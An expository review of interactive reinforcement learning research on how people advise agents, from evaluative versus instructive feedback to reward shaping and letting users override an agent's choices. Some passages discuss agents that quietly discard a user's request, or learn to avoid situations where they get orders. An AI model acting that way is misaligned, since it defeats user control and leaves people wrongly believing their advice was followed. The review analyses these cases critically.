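### Telling the agent what to do, or judging what it did

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared how people give the two basic kinds of advice. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each trained an agent in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Ten could only give evaluative feedback, pressing a key to agree or disagree with the agent's last action. The other ten could only give informative advice, telling the agent to accelerate left or right next.

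The students first had a five-minute introduction that included the best strategy, which is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. They then had half a second at each step to give advice, and could lengthen or shorten this window. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired of helping.

| Measure | Informative advice | Evaluative feedback | p-value |
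|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that was right | 94.9% | 48.5% | below 0.001 |
| Share of steps with advice | 47.3% | 26.9% | 0.11 |
| Number of steps with advice | More than twice as many | | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the form of advice made no difference. Bignold and colleagues counted anything up to 0.1146 as significant because they had few participants. This threshold is lenient and equals the p-value of one of their own results. The difference in the share of steps is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so it could be due to chance. They also conclude that people giving informative advice were willing to help for longer, since those people advised on more steps, although most people in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent.

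Instructions were much more accurate than judgements. At two steps a second, the averages work out to about 54 right and 3 wrong instructions per minute, compared with about 16 right and 17 wrong judgements. Under policy shaping, the agent would learn nothing from judgements that are right only half the time.

The instructions had no advantage in information here, since "left or right" and "agree or disagree" each carry at most one bit. The difference came from people making fewer errors and advising more often when they gave instructions. Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused the errors. An instruction to go left is probably still right one step later, because the best action stays the same for many steps in a row, whereas a late judgement applies to the agent's next action, which an untrained agent chooses largely at random.

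People's generosity with praise probably contributed as well, since 66% of their judgements were positive on average. If the agent had picked at random among its three actions, only one of which was right, and people had praised 66% of its choices without looking, about 45% of their judgements would have been correct, which is only a little below the actual figure.

People may be better judges than this result suggests, because the agent applied every judgement to its latest action. *Deep TAMER*, which allows for delay, might have recovered much of what they meant. The students also knew the best strategy, whereas a taxi passenger often knows only whether he liked the result. Bignold and colleagues measured the rate and accuracy of advice, but did not set out to measure how well the agents learned from it.

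*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by the same team, proposes richer advice in the form of rules, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". When the user disagrees with the agent's plan, the system shows how the current situation differs from the one in which the user gave the earlier advice. The user then recommends an action and names a condition that separates the two cases. If this takes 40 seconds and a simple instruction takes one second, the rule saves time only after it replaces more than 40 instructions. A passenger who drinks coffee every morning would pass that number quickly, but a passenger on a single ride might not. The experiments used simulated teachers, so they don't show how long people need to write such rules.

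### Frustration and the minutes people are willing to give

People can stop giving advice whenever they like, so a form of advice that annoys them may help the agent less overall, even if it helps more per minute. Suppose one form raises the agent's score by 4 points a minute, but the user gets annoyed and stops after ten minutes. Another raises it by only 3 points a minute, but the user continues for twenty. The first form adds 40 points in total and the second adds 60.

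In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) measured teachers' frustration as well as the agent's learning. Their agent follows a spoken instruction immediately and for a set number of steps. It stores the instruction for each state it passes through during those steps, and follows it again on later visits unless the teacher gives a new one. In states with no stored instruction, the agent chooses actions by ordinary reinforcement learning.

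For the 2018 preprint, Krening and Feigh had 24 people aged 18 to 62 each train the Newtonian agent and a policy-shaping agent, in random order. None was a machine-learning expert, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each agent had to find an injured person in a small building and take him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. Participants trained the Newtonian agent with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the policy-shaping agent with spoken judgements in their own words, such as "That's great", which a program classified as positive or negative.

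People gave the two agents similar numbers of inputs (no significant difference, p = 0.26). They spent less time training the Newtonian agent (p = 0.0008), and it earned a higher average reward (p < 0.0001). They also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005) and more intelligent, and thought it better at completing the task as they had intended (p = 0.035). That last rating comes closer than the reward to measuring what the user wanted. These results are good evidence that instructions can improve an agent more than judgements do, both per signal and per minute of training.

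However, the two agents differed in more than the form of advice. The Newtonian agent obeyed immediately, while advice to the policy shaping agent only changed how likely it was to take an action. The program that sorted the judgements was trained on film reviews, and any mistakes it made could harm only the policy shaping agent's results. Krening and Feigh traced frustration mainly to whether people felt powerless, whether they could follow the agent's choices, how complicated the instructions were and whether the agent obeyed immediately. People did not mention training time or reward. Making a judgement-based agent react quickly and visibly might therefore remove much of the difference.

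The same research found that people get frustrated when an agent follows their advice only some of the time, because it seems to ignore them. This is a problem for methods such as Liang and Cruz's, in which the agent reuses stored advice less and less often. This protects the agent from old mistakes, but a passenger who sees the taxi fail to follow his earlier request will probably repeat it, which uses up the time that storing the advice was supposed to save.

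### How people teach when they have only one channel

People also use a simple signal to convey more than its designers intended. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. People could use the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could attach it to an object. They were paid between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one succeeded in teaching her the task.

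The experimenters had told participants that rewards were feedback and that they could not give Sophie instructions. Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Sophie had done nothing with the object that deserved a reward, so they must have been telling her to pick it up. The learning algorithm instead credited the reward to her last action. People will therefore give instructions even through an interface that accepts only judgements, and the agent will process them as feedback.

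In a second paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed Sophie so that people could guide her next action as well as reward her last one. In a second user study, her learning improved significantly on several measures. People were already trying to give this kind of guidance, so providing a channel for it presumably takes them little extra effort, which makes this one of the better arguments for richer advice.

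About 70% of the rewards in the original study were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped scolding because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

The researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on, but it increased over the first three quarters, and by then many people were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback because they noticed it was helping. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they saw that it made no difference. People therefore seem willing to make an effort if they can see a result, which agrees with what Krening and Feigh found about frustration. This also means that a richer feedback channel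 needs an agent that visibly uses it.

### What simulated teachers leave out

A typical simulated teacher bases its feedback on the task's real reward, or on the choice of an agent that has already learned the task, and responds immediately. It applies the same standard throughout training and praises only what deserves praise. People get bored, and their feedback arrives late and is biased towards praise. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's standards also rise as the agent improves.

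People also tire as they give advice, and the mistakes they then make can sharply reduce the value of each minute they spend. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who faced a stream of questions from a learning robot said they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching. If a right signal is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% cuts the average value of a signal from 0.8 to 0.2.

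Some benchmarks make their simulated teachers imperfect on purpose. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five faults from B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021:

- a stochastic teacher usually prefers the better clip, but chooses partly at random when the clips are close
- a myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning
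- a mistaken teacher reverses its answer with a fixed probability
- a skipping teacher declines to answer some questions
- an indifferent teacher calls two clips equal when their total rewards are similar

These tests are useful, but none of the five makes the teacher respond later, tire or become more demanding as training goes on. All five also produce the teacher's feedback by distorting the task's own reward, so the teacher never has a goal that differs from the task's.

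Bignold's team based its simulated teachers on how accurately and how often the students had actually given advice, which is a better start. It then halved both figures to create a pessimistic version, whose judgements were right only 24% of the time. But when there are only two options, a judge who is wrong 76% of the time is quite informative, because an agent could reverse each judgement. A tired person's accuracy is more likely to drift towards 50%, where the labels carry no information.

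A simulated teacher can also lead researchers to reject a good method. Krening and Feigh tested their agent with a program that offered advice at a random 20% of steps. When each instruction lasted five steps instead of one, the agent did better at first but worse later, because it kept walking into walls until the program happened to correct it, whereas a person would have corrected it at once. With two well-chosen instructions, "down" and "right", each lasting five steps, the agent completed the task in ten steps every time. With four instructions, it followed a longer route that kept away from the radiation, finishing in twelve steps and earning 100 points instead of 102. Krening and Feigh write that they might have discarded the longer-lasting instructions if they had relied on the random program.

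The most serious omission when comparing forms of advice with a simulated teacher is the time a person would need to give each one. A program can produce a true reason as quickly as a click, so simulation tends to make richer advice look better than it is. It shows how much an agent could gain from perfect reasons, but a human adviser still has to find the reason, put it into words and get it right.

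### Real people beside simulated ones

Several recent studies have compared training the same system on feedback from people and on feedback from a program, and some found only small differences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven sets of recorded behaviour. Average task scores were 78.6 with the program's choices and 75.5 with people's. The drop came entirely from two sets involving a simulated two-legged walker, where scores fell from 108.1 to 90.8 and from 66.3 to 59.4. On the other five sets, which involved a hopping robot and a robot arm, people's choices led to slightly better scores overall.

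*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small gap in performance between agents trained on eight people's ratings of clips and agents trained on simulated ratings. But the people often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards, which the simulated teacher did not do. They may have been inconsistent or cared about something the reward omitted, and the task score can't show which.

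In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips, each with its total reward displayed above it to help them decide close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. Such an answer would count as an error under B-Pref's mistaken teacher model, but the taxi passenger might give advice precisely to express that kind of preference.

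The results also depend on how the experimenter frames the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge 50 pairs of clips in a particular way. When they learned to judge regret, meaning how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done, the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often than with an untrained group. When they learned to judge the total reward within each clip, the results were comparatively poor. A few minutes of instruction can therefore change how useful a comparison is without changing its form, so that time should count as part of the effort.

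Simulated teachers thus seem a fair guide to real ones when people watch recorded clips, want what the reward measures and give simple answers. These studies don't test whether people give reasons, traits or instructions as well as a program does. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that results from simulated and real teachers can differ, and that few studies evaluate the user's experience. It also describes a teaching method that all kinds of users found easy in a small grid but that failed in a version of Super Mario, even for experts. The trials by Bignold and by Krening and Feigh used small, simple tasks.

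### The experiment that would settle it

A fair test would have the same people train the same agent on the same task for the same length of time, changing only the form of advice. EXPAND's test with people came close to this, but it had only three trainers, who all wanted a high score. Krening and Feigh had each person train both agents, but they let people stop when they liked, and they changed how the agent responded as well as what people said to it.

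A suitable experiment could use a simulated taxi. Each participant would train it for twenty minutes a day over several days, using a different form of advice each day: buttons, comparisons, buttons plus marked reasons, named traits or spoken instructions. The order would vary between participants, and the twenty minutes would include learning the interface and watching the replays. Each form needs its own learning rule, because an instruction can't go into a formula for comparisons. The experimenters should therefore spend equal effort tuning each rule and make the taxi react equally quickly to every form of advice. Otherwise the experiment would again compare algorithms rather than forms of advice.

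The experimenters would also give each person a private wish, such as a gentle ride while drinking coffee or a quick ride to the station. After each session, the taxi would drive new routes without its trainer. The experimenters would mainly report how well it satisfied the wish per minute of training, and would report the task score separately. Afterwards, participants could choose to continue without pay, which would show how many more minutes they were willing to give.

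If each person tries every form of advice, the experiment needs fewer people, because differences between people largely cancel. About 34 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two forms, and comparing all five forms with one another would require more. The trial by Bignold and colleagues had ten people in each of two separate groups. With groups of that size, the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

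The wishes should include some that people can state and some that they can only recognise. A passenger can say "slow down while I am drinking coffee" in a few seconds, so instructions should easily outperform comparisons in that case. But a person may have nothing useful to say about how a humanoid should walk to look natural, and twenty minutes of comparisons could achieve more than twenty minutes of trying to describe the gait.

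## What an agent should do when advice conflicts with its task

When advice conflicts with its task, an agent should distinguish advice meant to help with the task from a request that expresses a separate preference. Suppose a passenger tells an agent driving a taxi to slow down. He may know that the road ahead is full of potholes and believe that a slower taxi will reach the station sooner. The agent can check that advice against the reward and should discard it if slower trips keep earning less. But the passenger may just want to drink his coffee. In that case he never claimed that slowing down would save time, so the agent shouldn't treat the lower reward as evidence that he was mistaken and drop his request.

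Advice may be an attempt to help the agent with its task or a statement of what the user wants. One way to tell which is to ask whether the user would withdraw the advice on learning that it lowers the agent's score. The agent can't work this out from the words alone, since two passengers may ask it to slow down for different reasons, but it could tell the passenger that slowing down will add a minute and ask whether he still wants it to.

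Research on bad advice mostly assumes that the user is trying to help. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) describes human advice as "meant to aid the agent in achieving the task" that the reward specifies. On that assumption, a good method speeds up learning when the advice is right and does no lasting damage when it is wrong.

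### Bonuses that cancel along the way

A designer can pay the agent a bonus for following advice, but a badly chosen bonus changes the task. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

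The slides explain a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which bonuses avoid this. Their answer was potential-based shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where φ(s) is the potential of state s. Over three steps, with each bonus discounted as usual, the additions come to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

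The potentials of the states in between cancel, however many there are. If the journey ends at s₃ and the designer has given that end state a potential of zero, only −φ(s₀) remains. Every route from s₀ loses that same amount, so

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − φ(s)

and neither the ranking of the actions nor any of their advantages changes.

Suppose somebody enters the coffee drinker's wish as a potential of 2 for driving slowly with a cup in view, and 0 for every other state. In the example where holding speed returns 8.1 and slowing for one step returns 7.29, slowing down earns a bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Speeding up again one step later brings a penalty of 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8. The two cancel, so the return for slowing is still 7.29 and its advantage is still −0.81. Staying slow for longer adds a penalty of 0.2 per step, and the discounted bonuses and penalties still add up to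 zero by the end of the ride, as they would with a potential of 200.

The potential still affects how quickly the agent learns. Bahrpeyma describes a proof that, for Q-learning with a simple table of values, these bonuses have the same effect as using φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. This holds if the agent normally takes the action with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random. The advice is therefore a first guess, which the agent corrects through experience. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on the distance to a goal and on subgoals could reduce learning time substantially. A poor guess can slow learning, because the theorem covers only the best policy and not the time the agent takes to find it.

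The passenger can't change this result by repeating his advice. The bonuses still cancel if the potentials change during training, provided that each bonus uses the values current when the agent leaves one state and arrives in the next. However, a mistake in the potentials at the end of the journey would make the agent follow his advice. If the designer gave a potential of 2 to "arrived after a gentle ride" and 0 to "arrived after a fast one", the last term would differ between routes. Slowing would gain 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31, which would bring its total to 8.60, compared with 8.1 for the fast ride.

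Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus not based on a potential may lead to a policy that is worse under the original reward. A designer should therefore use potentials if the advice is only meant to help the agent learn its task, but must avoid them if the taxi is meant to respect the coffee drinker's wish.

People don't naturally give advice as potentials. A 2015 method learned a potential from any advice expressed as a reward, supposedly without changing the best policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own method, PIES, pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training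 and gradually reduces the push to zero. They tested it with advice generated by a formula and measured success by how well the agents did the task. In these experiments, the agents learned faster from useful advice and recovered from misleading advice. Because PIES preserves the best policy by phasing out the advice, the coffee drinker's request will eventually have no influence on the agent.

### A learned weight on the advice

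Fading all advice on a fixed schedule also throws away advice that would have stayed useful. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Yujing Hu and colleagues instead let the system learn how much each piece of advice is worth. The agent trains on

task reward + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where f is the bonus from the advice and z is a weight that can differ between states and actions. An outer process adjusts z. It judges each setting by the task reward alone that the resulting policy earns, so it can keep the advice where it helps and reduce it elsewhere.

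Suppose f gives the taxi a reward of 1 for slowing down when the passenger has a cup. With z = 1, slowing is worth 7.29 + 1 = 8.29, more than the 8.1 for holding speed, so the taxi slows. But the outer process counts only the 7.29, so it favours lowering z. Once z falls below 0.81, the taxi drives as if the passenger had said nothing. The weight may then fall to zero or stop above it, but either way the passenger isn't notified.

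### Overriding the agent's choice

A user who controls the agent's next action doesn't need to outweigh the reward. In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) multiply the agent's probability for each action by the adviser's, as policy shaping does, and rescale the results to sum to one.

If the taxi would hold speed with a probability of 0.9 and slow down with 0.1, and the passenger suggests slowing with a strength of 0.8, the adviser's probabilities are 0.2 for holding speed and 0.8 for slowing. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.18 for holding speed and 0.08 for slowing, so the taxi slows with a probability of 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. An order puts all of the adviser's probability on one action, and the taxi obeys at once. When nobody gives advice, the adviser's probabilities are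 equal and have no effect.

Methods that adjust a policy directly normally go wrong if somebody else changes the actions, because they rely on every action being drawn from the policy's own probabilities. Plisnier and colleagues avoid this by building the multiplication into the policy network, so training accounts for the advice. They tested the method in a grid of five rooms, with a program as the teacher, and measured success by the task's reward. With about 1,000 interventions over 1,000 episodes, advice raised returns early on, while punishing wrong choices made no detectable difference at that stage. In another comparison, 700 pieces of advice led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 punishments.

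Suggestions and orders have different long-term effects. As the taxi learns that holding speed earns more, its own probability of slowing approaches zero. A suggestion multiplies that probability, so it eventually has no effect. An order always works when the user gives it, but the agent may learn to avoid situations in which it receives orders. Plisnier and colleagues show this in a task with two states. In the first, the agent can take a reward of 1 or move on to the second, where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If a confused adviser always orders the wrong action in the second state, an agent trained with their method learns to take the reward of 1 instead of moving on. An agent trained with Q-learning keeps moving on and losing 10, because Q-learning values the second state as if the agent could choose the right action there.

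Plisnier and colleagues count this as a success for their method, and it is one when the person's help is mistaken. It looks worse when the order expresses what the person wants. If a taxi could choose its passengers and lost reward whenever the coffee drinker ordered it to slow down, it might learn not to pick him up. A taxi trained with Q-learning would keep picking him up, because Q-learning estimates the value of the ride as if he never intervened.

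### What happened when the advice was bad

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), people give a video-game agent one action for each kind of object, such as jumping to the right for a coin, without saying how far away the object should be. The agent tries the action a set number of times, for example 25, in every position relative to the object and records the results. After that, it relies only on its own experience.

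Five people gave advice for a version of Mario, and one of the researchers wrote deliberately harmful advice. Success meant a higher game reward. After 400 rounds of learning, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16% of the chasms it encountered, while the agents with harmful advice and with no advice each fell into 34%. The harmful advice therefore did no lasting damage, although it made the agent play worse at first.

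Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than harmful advice. When a coin was above and to the right of Mario, the agent quickly learned negative values for harmful advice, so almost any alternative looked better. It learned positive values for mediocre advice and was slower to find something better. The coffee drinker's request would probably have the same effect as mediocre advice, since slowing down still earns 7.29 out of a possible 8.1. The taxi might keep slowing for cups for a while, but only because it hadn't yet learned that it could earn more.

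People can give bad advice without meaning to. When Krening and colleagues asked the five participants to complete a spoken sentence naming one action for each object, almost all the advice became "jump". Jumping straight up eventually loses the level. The same people gave more varied advice when they could talk freely or choose from a list with pictures, so the researchers attributed the repetition to the mental effort of completing the sentence.

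Sensible advice can also do harm because of how a method applies it. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that describe a game by its objects and the relations between them. In a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a baby kangaroo. The researchers gave the agent the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and applied it by raising the Q-value of going up above those of the other actions. The agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again, much like the circling bicycle.

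Advice worked better when the agent asked for it. After each round of training, the agent found the state in which it was least certain what to do, and an expert named the preferred actions there. It could ask three questions in Kangaroo and five in the submarine game Seaquest. The expert could also say which facts mattered, such as low oxygen in Seaquest, so that the advice applied wherever those facts held. The agent followed stored advice only some of the time.

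The table shows how many rules from a reference list each trained policy satisfied. GPT-5, a language model, wrote the list, which had three rules for the simplest version of Kangaroo and four for the version with monkeys.

| Advice | Kangaroo, no threats | Kangaroo with monkeys | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Rule given beforehand | 100% | 25% | Not tested |
| Rule given beforehand, plus extra rewards | 67% | 25% | Not tested |
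| Action named on request | Not tested | 75% | 44% |
| Action and relevant facts given on request | Not tested | 100% | 75% |

Advice on request also raised rewards in a block-stacking task. The case against advice given beforehand is less clear. Golivand and colleagues write that the ladder rule badly damaged learning, but their table shows harm only when the rule is combined with extra rewards, and the difference is a single rule out of three. They didn't test advice on request in the version without threats, where the agent already learned well on its own. They describe the adviser only as an expert and report no study with ordinary users. The scores measure agreement with GPT-5's judgments of good play, so they don't show whether an agent would follow a request that good play doesn't require.

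### Telling the user which advice the agent rejected

If an agent recovers from bad advice and does well at its task, the adviser may wrongly assume that the agent followed the advice and that the advice was good. Verma and colleagues call the problem of correcting this belief advice-conformance verification. To address it, the agent should show the adviser how much of the advice it is using and which parts it has rejected.

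Their solution compares two "preference trees". A person sees pairs of images of the agent and picks the better one in each pair. The person then compares the winners in further rounds, as in a knockout tournament, until one image remains. The program condenses the results into a tree in which each image appears once. Suppose pose A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final. A goes at the top, with B and C below it, and D goes below C. The program turns these positions into rewards, such as 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B and D. It scores other poses by their similarity to the ones in the tree.

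The agent trains on the task reward plus this advice, with a learned weight on the advice, as in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*. At any point, the program can rerun the tournament from the same starting pairs, using the agent's combined reward to pick the winners. If the new tree differs from the person's tree, the agent has departed from the advice.

Verma and colleagues tried this on the simulated humanoid, whose task reward favours walking. When the advice was identical to the task reward, the two trees matched. In the other test, a person preferred images in which the humanoid stood straight. The trained humanoid walked nearly as well as possible, but its tree ranked bent postures above straight ones. From the walking alone, the adviser could have wrongly concluded that standing straight was the reason it walked so well.

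They then showed the two trees to 20 people. All of them saw that the trees expressed different preferences, and 17 (85%) correctly said that the second expressed a preference for bent postures. The question was fairly easy, since participants had read that the first tree represented a preference for a straight posture and only had to say whether the second represented a preference for a bent one. Participants also saw only trees that differed, so the result doesn't show how often people would see a conflict where there was none.

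The method has been tested only in this environment, and it derives the agent's tree from the combined reward, which may not match the agent's behaviour. If the taxi's learned weight is 0.5, the combined reward gives 0.5 for slowing near a cup and nothing for holding speed. A tree would therefore rank the gentle state higher and indicate that the taxi had accepted the advice. But slowing would be worth only 7.29 + 0.5 = 7.79 in total, so the taxi would still hold speed. A passenger would learn more from a count of how often the taxi slowed when he was holding a cup.

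Verma and colleagues call the preference for standing straight "bad advice" because it doesn't match the task reward, though they acknowledge that it may make sense to the person. The advice isn't bad if it comes from an owner who finds a stooping robot unpleasant to have around the house. The trees are useful to that owner only if the owner can then do something, such as insist on the request or accept a slower walk.

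### Who should have the last word

Potential-based bonuses, fading advice and learned weights all settle conflicts in favour of the task reward, and so of the designer who wrote it. This is reasonable if the reward is right. The designer can test a policy before anyone rides in the taxi and see its effects across a whole fleet, while a passenger sees one journey and may misjudge even that. But the reward may be wrong. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could score gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. An agent that rejects any advice that lowers its score under such a reward would reject advice that might have exposed the fault.

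The case for following the user's advice over the task is strongest when the consequences fall mainly on the user. The coffee drinker loses a minute of his own time, and he knows better than the designer how much he minds. Plisnier and colleagues want users to be able to take control whenever they judge it necessary. That goes too far for a taxi, because a passenger who is late for his train might order it to endanger a cyclist, who has no say.

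A fixed safety rule can protect a cyclist from both the passenger's advice and the designer's choice of reward weights. If a taxi's reward is a weighted sum, putting more weight on comfort can mean that it no longer brakes for a cyclist. A rule that gives an action a probability of zero can't be outweighed in this way, because the rule's probabilities are multiplied by the agent's, and zero times any other probability is still zero. Plisnier and colleagues suggest using such a backup policy as the adviser. However, if the user can also give absolute orders, multiplication fails when an order conflicts with the rule. If the user orders the taxi to hold its speed and the rule requires braking, every action has a probability of zero and the agent can't select one. The designer has to decide in advance that the rule comes first.

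Fixed rules, like rewards, can fail to anticipate some situations. A rule that the taxi must always keep up with traffic would prevent some accidents, but it would also forbid the coffee drinker's gentle ride. This is a reason to keep the list of rules short and limit it to serious harm, especially harm to people other than the user. The agent could then exclude the forbidden actions, follow the user's wishes among those that remain, and use the task reward to settle anything the user hasn't specified. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement.

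An agent shouldn't reject advice just because following it would lose reward. If a robot vacuum's owner tells it to stay still during an online meeting, it loses an hour's reward by complying, but nobody is harmed. The vacuum should stop, though it might reasonably ask when the meeting will end.
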